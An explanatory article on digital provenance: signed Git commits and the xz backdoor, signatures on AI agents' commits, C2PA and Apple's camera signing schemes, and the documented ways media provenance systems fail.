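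The chain doesn't prove who made a commit. Git takes the names, email addresses and dates from the settings of the computer that makes the commit. Ben can set his name to "Ana" and his clock to 6 March, then add a fourth commit saying "I agreed to pay Ben double", and all the hashes will be correct. In 2021, attackers pushed malicious commits to the repository of the programming language PHP under the names of legitimate developers. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) describes that case and explains that the trick is easy because GitHub, the largest site for hosting repositories, links a commit to a user's profile if the email address matches, without checking that the user made it.

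Git also still uses its original hash function, SHA-1. LWN, a Linux news site, pointed out in October 2025 that a repository's integrity is no stronger than its hash. In 2017 researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. They had to construct both files together, so their method wouldn't let Ben replace a file that Ana wrote by herself. Git now rejects files that show signs of this attack, and its developers plan to make SHA-256 the default for new repositories in version 3.0. That version had no release date as of September 2026, according to DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the horizon*.

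### Three ways to sign

To sign a commit, Ana's software computes a signature over its contents, including the parent's ID, and stores the signature inside the commit. Ben can still type her name as the author, but he can't produce her signature. The parent's ID depends on everything before it, so her signature on commit 3 also fixes the contents of commits 1 and 2, though it doesn't show that she wrote or even read them.

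Developers have traditionally signed commits with PGP keys. Many now use SSH keys, which they often already have for logging in to servers. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* calls SSH the simplest to set up, but notes that a PGP key, unlike an SSH key, can expire or be revoked. With either kind, Ana has to keep a private key safe for years, and readers have to confirm that it is hers.

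Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, avoids long-lived keys. When Ana commits with its tool, gitsign, a browser window opens and she logs in with a service such as Google. Gitsign creates a temporary key, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate linking that key to her login, according to the security company Chainguard. The signature and certificate go into the commit.

The certificate has usually expired by the time anybody checks the commit. Gitsign therefore also sends the certificate and a hash of the commit's ID to a transparency log, a public list designed to let outsiders detect if the operator removes or alters an entry. The dated entry shows that Ana signed while the certificate was valid. According to Sigstore's *Gitsign FAQ*, the log is public by default and its entries may include users' email addresses. Logging has roughly the opposite effect to publishing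 old DKIM keys, because it leaves a lasting public record that a particular address signed something at a particular time.

Gitsign leaves no long-lived key on Ana's laptop for a thief to copy, but a thief who gets into her Google account can obtain certificates in her name. She could find the forged entries in the log if she checked it.

### What "Verified" means

GitHub puts a "Verified" badge on a commit if its signature is valid. For PGP and SSH, the signature must match a public key that a user has added to their account. GitLab also requires the committer's email address to be one that the user has confirmed, according to its *Sign commits and tags with SSH keys*. Neither site vouches for the code or the person's legal name.

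An unsigned commit normally gets no label, so Ben's forgery would appear on GitHub under Ana's profile with no warning. She can turn on "vigilant mode", which marks unsigned commits in her name as "Unverified". If Ben signs a commit with his own key but lists Ana as the author, vigilant mode changes the label to "Partially verified", because she may not have agreed to it.

GitHub checks a signature when it first receives the commit, and stores the result with a date. The badge stays even if the owner later revokes the key, which is useful for genuine commits made before a theft. However, if a thief uses the key for a week before Ana notices, the thief's commits keep their badges too.

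GitHub also signs edits that people make on its website, using its own key. Much like a DKIM signature, this shows that somebody was logged in to an account, and the user may not know it exists. These signatures make personal signing look far more common than it is. In *Claimed or Attested*, Mockus (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public commits. One GitHub key had signed for about 30 million different author names, while only 0.74% of all authors had used a personal key. Sharma and Kancherla left out bots and web edits, and found that about 10% of commits in 60 popular repositories were verified. The figure was 28% for security projects and under 3% for machine learning.

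Even a personal key may be hard to link to a person. Mockus looked up a random sample of 398 keys on a public key server and found 78, and 39 of those listed the email address on the commits.

### The xz backdoor

In March 2024, developers learned that a trusted maintainer had put a backdoor into xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. On some systems, the OpenSSH server, which administrators use to log in remotely, loads part of xz. The backdoor let anyone with a particular private key run commands on those systems without logging in.

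The attacker used the name Jia Tan. According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Tan's first patch, sent in October 2021, was harmless. Accounts that were probably fake then complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over some control. Collin was working unpaid and had mentioned his mental health problems. By the end of 2022 Tan could add commits directly, and in March 2023 Tan built a release. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, counted only eight malicious commits in 2.6 years of involvement. Much of the other work was documentation and translation, which built credibility and attracted little scrutiny.

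Tan hid most of the backdoor's code in the repository, disguised as test files for the compression software. The script that activated it was only in the release packages, which Linux distributions download and build from. Such packages often contain generated files that aren't in the repository, so the difference didn't look odd.

Tan's signatures on the bad packages were valid. Fedora, a Linux distribution, had included Tan's public key in its xz package since May 2023, as Björn Persson pointed out on a Fedora mailing list. Signature checks are meant to catch a stranger who swaps the file on its way to users, but here the project had authorised Tan to make the file.

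Signatures played no part in the discovery. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported noticing that remote logins were using too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was giving errors. A failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it. The backdoored versions had reached mostly test editions of Linux, and Przymus and Durieux knew of no case of anyone using the backdoor.

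Signatures were more useful after the backdoor was discovered. In *xz backdoor*, Collin, writing as Larhzu, stated that Tan had signed every package Tan created, and that any package with Collin's signature was Collin's own work. Users therefore knew which releases to suspect. Persson noticed that the same key had signed both the new packages and older ones on the project's original website. This made a simple break-in to the GitHub account unlikely. The remaining explanations were a long-planned attack or the theft of all of a developer's accounts along with the signing key.

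The commit history also gave Collin a list of nearly three years of work to review. But the names in it were only typed text. One commit that sabotaged a security feature names Collin as the committer. The *Timeline* doesn't rule out that Tan forged this, but calls it more likely that Collin missed the error. To reconstruct events, Przymus and Durieux also used GitHub's activity records and old mailing lists, which Tan could not rewrite.

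None of this identified the person behind the name. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan*, Colomar (2024) looked for clues in the commits' time zones, which came from the settings on Tan's computer. Within days Colomar found a mistake in the analysis, according to an exchange on the same mailing list. Even without the mistake, someone who spent years building a false identity could easily have set a false time zone.

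### Repositories as dated records

A writer could keep drafts in a repository to show what they wrote and when, for example if someone circulates a doctored version. They would need an independent timestamp, because they can set the dates in the commits themselves. Ana could send the commit ID, e07d, to a timestamping service, publish it in a newspaper or sign with gitsign, which puts a hash of the ID in Sigstore's log. GitHub's verification date also works for signed commits, if the reader trusts GitHub.

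One timestamp on the latest commit covers the whole history, because nobody could have computed e07d without the earlier commits. If Ana timestamps e07d on 5 March, she can prove that all three notes existed by then and that their text hasn't changed since, but not that she wrote the first one on 3 March, because she could have made all three commits on the 5th. To support the earlier date, she would have needed to timestamp 3f1a on 3 March.

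A timestamp also can't show that no other version existed. Suppose a forecaster wants to look infallible about ten yes-or-no questions. A short program can put each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers in its own repository, and a service that hashes many IDs together can timestamp them all at once. After the outcomes are known, the forecaster publishes the repository with ten correct answers, which has a genuine timestamp, and deletes the other 1,023. A laboratory could likewise timestamp several runs of an experiment and show only the best.

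Announcing a single public repository in advance makes it harder for the author to substitute another version later, because readers can save each new commit ID and will notice if the history is rewritten. A public log also helps, since unexplained entries under the author's address would suggest that other versions exist. But the author can still keep other versions elsewhere, under another name or unsigned.

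Nor does the record prove originality, since Ben could copy Ana's unpublished essay and timestamp it before she does.

### When an AI agent makes the commit

AI coding agents now make many commits, and their developers use different keys. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has signed all its commits since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). Before that, it couldn't work in repositories that required signatures. GitHub describes the badge on these commits as assurance that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it. Each commit names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. It also links to a record of the agent's work, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The signature covers the names and the link, so nobody can remove them without invalidating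 it, but it doesn't show that a person read the code.

Lee Robinson of Cursor, a coding tool, has announced that its cloud agents sign their commits by default too. Anthropic's tool for running Claude on GitHub leaves commits unsigned by default, but users can have them signed as the GitHub app or with an SSH key belonging to an account they choose. The same work by Claude can therefore carry a verified badge in the name of a bot or a person.

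An agent on a developer's computer normally uses the Git settings there. If Git is set to sign every commit and the key doesn't need a password or a touch each time, the agent's commits get the developer's signature. That signature shows only that the agent could use the developer's key.

Author names don't reliably show whether a person or an AI agent wrote a commit either. In the project described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), language models made all 2,778 commits, but 83.3% of them were under human accounts, mostly with no mention of an agent. Software can't reliably identify unlabelled agent commits. In *Agent or Human* (2026), Horikawa, Li and colleagues removed the labels from agents' commits and tested whether detectors could still recognise them. Labelled agent commits made up about 6% of commits, and at that rate only a third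 of those the best detector flagged were from agents. The true fraction may be somewhat higher than a third, because some of the commits counted as human could be unlabelled agent work. The team recommends that agents record their involvement when they commit.

Linux kernel documentation forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which is a typed legal statement, not a cryptographic signature. A human must review the agent's code, add that line and take full responsibility for it, and should disclose the agent's help in an "Assisted-by" line. The undated blog post *Co-authored-by is a lie* describes giving each agent its own signing key, held in a security chip so that nobody can copy it. This distinguishes Claude's commits from those of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, unless the developer pastes the code into a new commit and signs it personally.

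## How can a camera sign what it records?

A security chip can hold a camera's signing key, just as it can hold an AI agent's. The camera can then sign a photograph before its owner can alter it. Most cameras that do this follow *Content Credentials*, a specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The specification defines how to create, store and check signed records of a file's origin and editing history. Apps show these records to users under the same name.

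### From the sensor to the reader

Suppose Ben photographs a flooded street for a newspaper. Light falls on the camera's sensor, which turns it into a grid of raw brightness values. The camera's processor fills in the colours, corrects for the lens and compresses the result into an ordinary image file. It then creates the C2PA record:

1. The camera writes a list of statements, called assertions, such as the camera model, the time and the fact that a camera captured the image.
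2. It hashes the image and each assertion, and puts the hashes into a single claim.
3. A protected chip signs the claim with the camera's private key. The camera adds the assertions, claim, signature and certificate to the file as a block called a manifest.

Ana, the picture editor, crops the photograph. The camera's signature no longer matches the image, so her editing program adds a second manifest, signed with its own key, that refers to the first. The newspaper adds a third when it shrinks the picture for its website. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

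| Signer | Recorded action | Hash of the resulting image |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Captured the image at 14:05 | 5b20 |
| Editing program | Opened image 5b20 and cropped the left edge | c9e1 |
| Newspaper | Opened image c9e1 and resized it | 08fa |

A reader's validator starts with the newest manifest. It checks the signature, confirms that the signer's certificate leads back to an authority on a trust list, and compares the image's hash with 08fa. The trust list works like a browser's list of root authorities. According to Young and colleagues, C2PA has run a programme since 2025 that certifies products and decides which certificates belong on its official list. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that the C2PA specification fails to meet its own security goals.

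The validator can also check the signatures on the two older manifests, but it normally doesn't have the images that went with them. Without them, it can't confirm that Ana's program only cropped the picture, so the reader has to trust the program's record. If the manifest includes a thumbnail of the original, the reader can at least compare it with the final picture by eye.

The keys in this example belong to a camera, a program and a company. If Ben wants to sign the picture in his own name, he can add a separate signature. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* treats that signature as independent of the one from the device or program.

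### Finding a lost manifest

C2PA calls the hash of the image's bytes a hard binding. The hash has to skip the manifest, which can't contain its own hash, and the camera may leave out other parts too. Golaszewski and colleagues explain that leaving out the location lets a photographer delete it later without breaking the signature, but also leaves it unprotected.

Many websites remove the manifest from uploaded pictures. A soft binding is a way to find it again using a feature of the picture that survives small changes. One kind is a perceptual hash. A simple version shrinks the picture to 8 × 8 grey squares and records a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for each of the others. Recompressing the picture may change two or three of the 64 bits, whereas it would completely change a SHA-256 hash. Software can then search a database for the closest match. Unrelated pictures can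 also have similar perceptual hashes, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review each match.

The other kind is an invisible watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that encodes an identification number. The signer keeps a copy of the manifest in an online database under that number. If the picture turns up without its manifest, a detector reads the number from the pixels and retrieves the stored copy.

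The validator still has to compare the picture with the hash in that copy. Young and colleagues examined 60 possible combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and perceptual hashes. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in each of those, either the file had a valid manifest with a matching hash or a watermark led to a stored manifest with a matching hash.

If a website has recompressed the picture, the watermark may survive but the hash won't match. The stored manifest then suggests where the picture came from, but somebody could have altered the picture without removing the watermark. The team recommends keeping such results for forensic investigators, because the public might trust them too much. Social media sites routinely recompress pictures, so this greatly limits what watermarks can do there. The team also assumed that a secure online service had created and signed the media,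 so cameras may do worse. Skilled attackers can also remove watermarks.

### Why ordinary software isn't enough

A signature from an ordinary program shows only that the program received some pixels and signed them, not that they came from a lens. On a personal computer, the owner can modify the signing program. A security chip can stop the owner from copying the key, but Young and colleagues point out that it does little to stop a different program from using the key. Phones are better protected because they can detect tampering with the operating system and report whether the expected program is running. But in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) defeated Android's checks and got a valid camera signature onto an AI-generated image.

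An attacker may not need to alter the software. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) explains that in nearly all cameras and phones, the sensor sends its data to the processor without encryption or authentication. Shops sell adapters that convert a computer's video output into the signal a camera sensor would produce. An attacker can connect one inside a genuine phone and play an AI-generated video through it. The camera app will then sign the video as its own recording.

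Jang's proposed design protects the connection in four ways:

- The sensor and processor confirm each other's identity before exchanging data, which excludes the adapter.
- The sensor encrypts the pixels.
- It adds a message authentication code to each frame or packet, so the processor can detect changes.
- It numbers the frames, so an attacker can't record a valid frame and insert it again later.

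As with Ana's messages to Ben, the authentication codes are proof only to the recipient, which here is the processor. To give outsiders proof, the processor has to make a signature that anyone can verify. It does this in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the phone's main operating system can't read. Software there decrypts the pixels, checks the codes, produces the image file and signs a C2PA manifest with a private key that never leaves the area.

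Jang tested only part of this. The prototype connected a Sony sensor to a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, through a programmable chip that calculated the authentication codes. One frame of 1920 × 1232 pixels took about 10 million clock cycles. Video at 30 frames a second would therefore need at least 300 million cycles a second (300 MHz), which the module could not reach on that chip. Still photographs are much less demanding, since the same frame would take a tenth of a second at 100 MHz.

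Jang concludes that general-purpose programmable chips can't do this work in real time and that it needs dedicated encryption circuits, which many phone processors already have. Using dedicated circuits is sensible, but the test shows only that one custom module on one small chip was too slow, and a better module might have been fast enough. The encrypted connection, isolated signing and C2PA output are stages in a development plan, and Jang reports no measurements for them.

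### Apple's digital negative

The main camera sensor in the iPhone 18 Pro, on sale since September 2026, makes its own public-key signatures. Apple (2026) calls the feature Apple Reference Image. When the user turns it on, the sensor restarts in a mode that prevents its own software from changing the pixels. It then signs the raw data immediately after capture. A separate security chip signs details that aren't available to the sensor, such as the zoom setting. The phone stores the result as a "digital negative".

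Raw sensor data isn't a viewable picture, so somebody has to process it without introducing changes. Gregory (2026) explains this step in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, drawing partly on a briefing from Apple. If the user chooses to develop the negative, the phone sends it to Apple's servers, which check that the sensor and phone belong together, do the minimum processing needed and sign the finished image. The user can still edit the normal photograph, and anyone who receives both images can compare them to see what changed. This avoids the problem with Ana's crop, because the reader doesn't have to trust the editing program.

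All reference images carry the same Apple signature, so outsiders can't tell whether two of them came from one phone. This helps a photographer working under a hostile government, but not someone whose signed private pictures have been stolen. If Apple finds that a sensor is producing suspicious data, it can revoke that sensor's images without revealing whose they are.

Apple also narrows down when the user took the photograph. An ordinary trusted timestamp sets only the latest possible time. To set an earliest time as well, the iPhone collects signed time tokens from Apple, on average every 15 minutes, and includes the most recent one in the signed data. Nobody could have known that token before Apple issued it, so the data must have been signed afterwards. The phone requests a second token after taking the picture, which sets the latest possible time. If the phone is offline for a day,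 the gap between the two times could be a day or more.

With these designs, someone can still get a valid signature on a fake picture by photographing it on a screen, because the pixels do come from the sensor. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses this by using depth information to check whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat display. Apple runs a private AI model on the raw data to look for fraud, but Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the model checks for photographed screens.

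### Video, sound and live broadcasts

A single hash can cover a finished video, but only someone with the whole file can check it. If a viewer posts 20 seconds of an hour-long speech, the clip won't match the hash. The publisher can solve this by dividing the video into short segments and combining their hashes in a Merkle tree.

If a recording has four segments, A, B, C and D, the publisher hashes each one, then hashes the hashes of A and B together to get AB, and does the same with C and D to get CD. The publisher then hashes AB and CD together to get a single value for the whole recording, called the root, and signs it. Someone can prove that segment C is from the recording by supplying only C, the hash of D, AB and the signed root. The viewer's software hashes C, hashes the result together with D's hash to get CD, hashes AB and CD together, and checks that the result matches the root.

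The proof stays small for long recordings. An hour of video in two-second segments has 1,800 segments, but proving that one belongs to the recording takes at most 11 extra hashes, or 352 bytes. The proof also shows the segment's position, so software can detect that a clip jumps from B to D, as it could with numbered frames. An excerpt has to start and end at segment boundaries, because trimming a segment changes its hash. Shorter segments allow more precise excerpts but need more hashes.

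A live broadcaster can't calculate the root until the programme ends, but it can sign each segment as soon as it is complete, along with the name of the broadcast, the segment's number and the hash of the previous segment. This forms a chain like the one between Git commits, and viewers who join late can start checking from the first segment they receive. The broadcaster has to finish a segment before signing it, so two-second segments can delay the broadcast by up to two seconds. The extra delay is small for the many streaming services that already send video in segments. If a segment doesn't arrive, the viewer can't immediately tell whether the network lost it or somebody removed it.

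Streaming services also convert video to several quality levels to suit different connections. Each version has different bytes, so the broadcaster has to sign every version or let the service sign the converted copies. If the service signs them, the viewer has to trust the service as well.

Segment signatures also work for audio, but phone networks recompress speech and sometimes lose parts of it, which breaks the signatures. It is also harder to detect a loudspeaker with a microphone than a screen with a depth-sensing camera. If someone plays a cloned voice into a recorder that signs its output, the recording will have a valid signature even though the voice is fake.

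### Proving an edit without showing the original

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust Ana's editing program. Such a proof lets people check that a statement is true without seeing the private information behind it. Ana would prove that she has an original picture with a valid signature from Ben's camera, and that cropping it at certain coordinates gives exactly the picture she published.

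To make the proof, Ana's computer turns the signature check and the crop into a large set of equations. The original pixels are part of the solution, and the proof shows that she has a solution without revealing it. To check the proof, the reader's software needs the published picture, the list of edits and the camera's public key.

This would be especially useful for hiding part of a photo. A photographer could blur a protester's face and prove that nothing else had changed without showing anyone the original, whereas an Apple reference image would reveal the face. But a proof can establish only which edits someone made, and a permitted edit may still mislead. For example, cropping could remove a police officer standing next to the protester.

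The main obstacles have been computing time and cost. In *VerITAS*, Datta, Chen and Boneh (2024) generated a proof for a 30-megapixel, 90-megabyte image in just over 13 minutes, using about $0.54 of rented computing. Checking it took less than two seconds in a browser. A newspaper could afford that for an important photograph, but a social network couldn't do it for every upload. If time and cost rise in proportion to the number of pixels, one minute of high-definition video at 30 frames a second would take more than a day and cost about $67. Newer methods may well be faster, but as of late 2026 no major camera or editing program appears to offer these proofs.

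### What is in use in late 2026

Google's Pixel 10 phone signs photographs in C2PA format, and its camera app has the highest security rating that C2PA currently gives. Apple's reference images are optional. Apple (2026) said the feature would not be available in China at launch, and that iPhone 18 Pro users in the European Union could develop and view reference images but not capture them. Apple also promised support later in 2026 for SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated media.

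Young and colleagues list the Leica M11-P, Canon's EOS R1 and R5 Mark II, and the Nikon Z6 III among the dedicated cameras with C2PA signing, although Nikon revoked the Z6 III's certificate in November 2025. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony recently opened its service to individual photographers. As of December 2026, the service covers still images but not video, though some newer camcorders from various makers do sign video.

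Readers benefit only if apps show the results. Sood (2026) reported in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that Google Messages on Android now displays Content Credentials for photos, video and audio. Users have to press and hold the item, tap "Info" and look for "How this was made", which most people probably won't do unless they are already suspicious. YouTube labels some videos as "captured with a camera". Gregory names OpenAI and TikTok among companies using C2PA, but Young and colleagues found that platforms display the information in very different ways.

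The European Union and California have both passed laws that should make these records more common. Young and colleagues set out the timetable as it stood in January 2026:

| From | Law | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | EU AI Act | Providers of generative AI must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, as far as is technically feasible. |
| August 2026 | California AI Transparency Act | Providers of generative AI must put a hidden disclosure in their output, offer users a visible one and make a detection tool public. |
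| January 2027 | California AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms must look for provenance data in a recognised format, keep it where feasible and let users inspect it. |
| January 2028 | California AI Transparency Act | Makers of new phones, cameras and audio recorders for sale in the state must give users the option of adding hidden provenance data. |

By then, the European Commission had proposed giving providers of AI systems already on the market more time to add the markings. Companies that break the EU rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher.

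The EU duty applies to synthetic media and doesn't require cameras to sign genuine pictures. From 2028, California will require manufacturers to offer provenance data, but users will be able to leave it off.

Young and colleagues worry that California's rules accept any widely used format, including the unsigned dates and locations that cameras have stored in image files for decades. Anyone can edit this data with free software, and platforms may soon have to display it.

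## Where do provenance schemes for media fail?

Signed provenance records are harder to fake than the unsigned dates and locations in ordinary image files, but they can still mislead. Flaws in the design or the software can let forgeries through. A camera can correctly sign a picture of something false. Websites often remove the records from genuine pictures. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objects that the makers of trusted devices could end up deciding whose evidence people believe.

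### Flaws in the C2PA design

In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, published the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They studied version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and the programme that certifies products. C2PA claims to meet two security goals, and the team added three more that it considers essential for any provenance system.

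| Goal | Requirement | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect changes to the credentials. | C2PA |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes to the protected parts of the file. | C2PA |
| Timestamp agreement | The signing device and the validator agree on the timestamp. | UMBC team |
| Validator consistency | Validators with the same specification version and trust lists reach the same verdict. | UMBC team |
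| Strong file integrity | Validators detect changes to any part of the file. | UMBC team |

The team tested the design with CPSA, a program UMBC uses to look for structural weaknesses in protocols. CPSA assumes an attacker can read, block, copy and rearrange every message but can't break the cryptography. The researchers describe what one participant has seen, such as a validator that has accepted a file, and CPSA searches for every sequence of events that could have led to this. If the camera and the validator end up with different values in any of those sequences, the design has a gap, even if every programmer implements it perfectly.

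According to UMBC's *Talk* (2026), the camera and the validator always agree on the assertions but not on the timestamp. The camera's signature protects the picture and the assertions, and the timestamp protects the signature. But the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so someone can replace the timestamp without invalidating the signature.

Suppose Ben's camera signs the flood picture in March and gets a timestamp that day. In June, someone gets a new timestamp for the same signature and replaces the old one with it. The validator then shows the June date, with no warning that it may not be the original. An honest timestamping service won't backdate anything, so this swap can only make a picture look newer. But it can make an original look newer than a doctored copy, which would defeat Starling Lab's rule of usually believing the earlier version. The team suggests putting timestamped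 evidence among the signed assertions, where nobody can replace it.

Another weakness is that the signature doesn't cover some parts of the file, such as the location in pictures from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. The UMBC team changed the location in one of these pictures, and a validator called Proofmode Verify displayed the false location without detecting the change. Buchanan (2026), in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, used unprotected parts of a file to make a picture of winning lottery numbers appear to predate the draw. The UMBC team recommends additional signatures for these parts. For example, a separate signature on the location and the picture's hash would let Ben delete the location but not change it.

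The most damaging finding is that C2PA doesn't require validators to check whether a certificate has been revoked, so a thief can go on using a stolen key after its owner has reported the theft. C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, because the only method it allows is to ask an online service about a particular certificate, which can tell the service whose picture somebody is looking at. C2PA forbids the alternative of downloading a list of all revoked certificates and searching it privately. The team points out that such lists protect privacy much better, so C2PA seems to have given up an essential check to avoid a problem that its own rules made worse.

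Genuine credentials can also stop working too soon. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. The team attributes such failures partly to expired certificates, and notes that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A trusted timestamp can prevent this by showing that the device signed while its certificate was valid. A phone with no signal can't request one, so the Pixel 10 issues its own timestamps from a protected clock that keeps running offline as long as the phone stays on (Google, 2025).

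Different validators sometimes give contradictory results for the same file, even about whether AI made it. Under version 2.2 of the specification, claims didn't include the version they followed, validators could ignore malformed fields, and several critical features were optional. Certification doesn't solve this, because it relies largely on what companies report about their own products, without anyone examining the source code, and sets no security requirements for validators. Young and colleagues note that it does now enforce security levels for the certificates that devices use to sign, so it is better evidence about a camera than about a validator.

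Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five goals, and that nobody should rely on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. This is harsher than their February announcement, which credited C2PA with making changes to assertions detectable. Compromised keys seem to explain the difference. An attacker can't change a signed assertion unnoticed without a compromised key, but an attacker who has one can sign anything, and a validator that doesn't check for revocation will accept it.

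C2PA doesn't appear to have published a direct reply. Version 2.3 of the specification, released in January 2026, includes some of the team's suggestions, as does the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of the team's remaining concerns, according to the team.

### The Nikon Z6 III

The problem of validators not checking for revocation had already arisen with a Nikon camera. In August 2025 Nikon released a software update that added C2PA signing to the Z6 III, its first product to have it. The service was aimed mainly at news organisations and others who need a high level of trust, although it was still officially in beta.

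About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack found a serious flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera would sign the combined picture even if part of it came from a camera without C2PA. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service.

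Over the next few weeks, Horshack used the flaw to get a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signed image was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen, and he didn't need to break any cryptography.

The suspension only stopped more people from installing certificates. Cameras that already had one could continue signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service, which removed the certificate. Nikon then emailed users that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued, and that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers therefore lost their evidence too. Timestamps couldn't restore it, because the flaw had existed since the launch and no signature dated from a safe period. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025)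 reported the email in September, whereas Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November.

The revocation did little to warn readers. C2PA's software for developers can check for revoked certificates, but the available validators didn't do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his forgeries failed validation. He asked the developers of one popular tool to make the check automatic. In 2026, the UMBC team tested one of his signed AI images. Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither reported that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

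Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. The company promised to announce when the service would resume, but as of December 2026 it doesn't appear to have done so.

### Signed pictures of false scenes

Even if Nikon had fixed the flaw before launch, Horshack could still have photographed the pug on a screen. Google's *Building trust on YouTube* calls this trick "air-gapping". A recording of a screen showing synthetic content isn't eligible for YouTube's "captured with a camera" label, but YouTube depends on the camera's manufacturer to detect the screen. Google warns that some manufacturers may be better at this than others. According to Gregory, specialist apps for recording evidence have checked for photographed screens for some time.

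Depth data, which Sony uses, can show that a subject is flat. However, posters, paintings and printed documents are flat, and a journalist may have a good reason to photograph a computer screen. A distant skyline also gives a camera little depth to measure. It would therefore be safer for a validator to report that the subject looks flat than to label the picture fake.

Motion can also help show whether a camera is filming a real scene or a screen. If someone moves a camera sideways while filming a real street, a nearby lamp post shifts across the picture more than the buildings behind it. If they film a screen instead, the lamp post and the buildings shift together, apart from any movement in the video being shown. Software could compare these shifts with readings from the phone's motion sensors. This should work better for video than for a single photograph, but a phone on a tripod would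 provide no movement to compare. No published tests appear to measure how often depth or motion checks catch a determined forger.

Neither check detects a staged scene, because actors and props have depth and move naturally. In *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation Will Do More Harm*, an ACLU article, Gillmor and Stanley (2024) add that an attacker could use false GPS signals to make a secure camera sign the wrong location. They also point out that people can mislead with genuine footage by choosing what to film, how to frame it and what to cut.

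### When credentials and a watermark disagree

A signed record can also mislead by omission, even if every statement in it is true. C2PA doesn't require a signer to disclose that AI made a picture, so the signer can record an edit and leave out where the picture came from. But if the AI generator added an invisible watermark, the watermark will still identify the picture as synthetic.

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could catch such files by checking both signals. They generated 500 pictures with an AI model and made versions of them with and without a watermark, and with honest, misleading or no credentials. They also made copies of the watermarked pictures with extra compression, cropping or screenshot-like damage, and gave these the misleading credentials, for a total of 3,500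 files.

The watermark was 256 bits long, and the detector counted it as present if at least 192 of them (75%) matched. A picture without the watermark should match on about half the bits by chance. If each bit is like an independent coin toss, the probability of matching 192 or more is less than one in a million billion.

The two signals can combine in these ways:

| | AI watermark found | No AI watermark found |
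|---|---|---|
| **Valid credentials** | Consistent if the credentials disclose AI, contradictory if they don't | Only the credentials give evidence |
| **No valid credentials** | Only the watermark gives evidence | Neither gives evidence |

The software classified all 3,500 files correctly. As far as the team knew, no validator in use made this comparison, although it is technically simple.

The software can find only contradictions, and only if it is set to check for the right watermark, so its perfect score doesn't mean that it can recognise fakes. AI had made every picture in the test, including those with valid credentials and no watermark, which the team classed as "authenticated content". The team also signed the files with a certificate it had made itself. A validator that used C2PA's official trust list shouldn't recognise that signer, so a real forger would need a program on the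 list to sign the misleading record.

When the signals contradict each other, the watermark detector may be wrong. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that Google's detector had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

An attacker can also exploit an accurate label. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attack" for tricks that make genuine material look synthetic or synthetic material look genuine. For example, to discredit Ben's flood picture, someone could use an AI tool to change a small patch of sky, then circulate the result with a correct label saying AI had edited it. Many readers would probably conclude that the flood was fake. Young and colleagues recommend that validators show where the edit was and, when possible,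 a thumbnail of the original. Readers could then see that nobody had altered the street.

### Missing and broken credentials

Removing credentials is easier than faking them. C2PA states in its security guidance that it offers no protection against the complete removal of a manifest. A writer for Android Authority easily removed the credentials from Pixel 10 pictures but failed in several basic attempts to fake them.

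People also remove credentials by accident. A screenshot is a new file, so it doesn't contain the original picture's manifest. If a website keeps the manifest but recompresses the picture, a validator may give the same warning as it would for tampering. The website could avoid this by checking the manifest before recompressing the picture, then signing the new version itself, as the newspaper did with Ben's picture.

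Many AI-generated pictures are never labelled. Rijsbosch and colleagues surveyed AI image generators and found that only 38% had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels (cited by Nemecek and colleagues). The lack of an AI label is therefore poor evidence that a picture is genuine.

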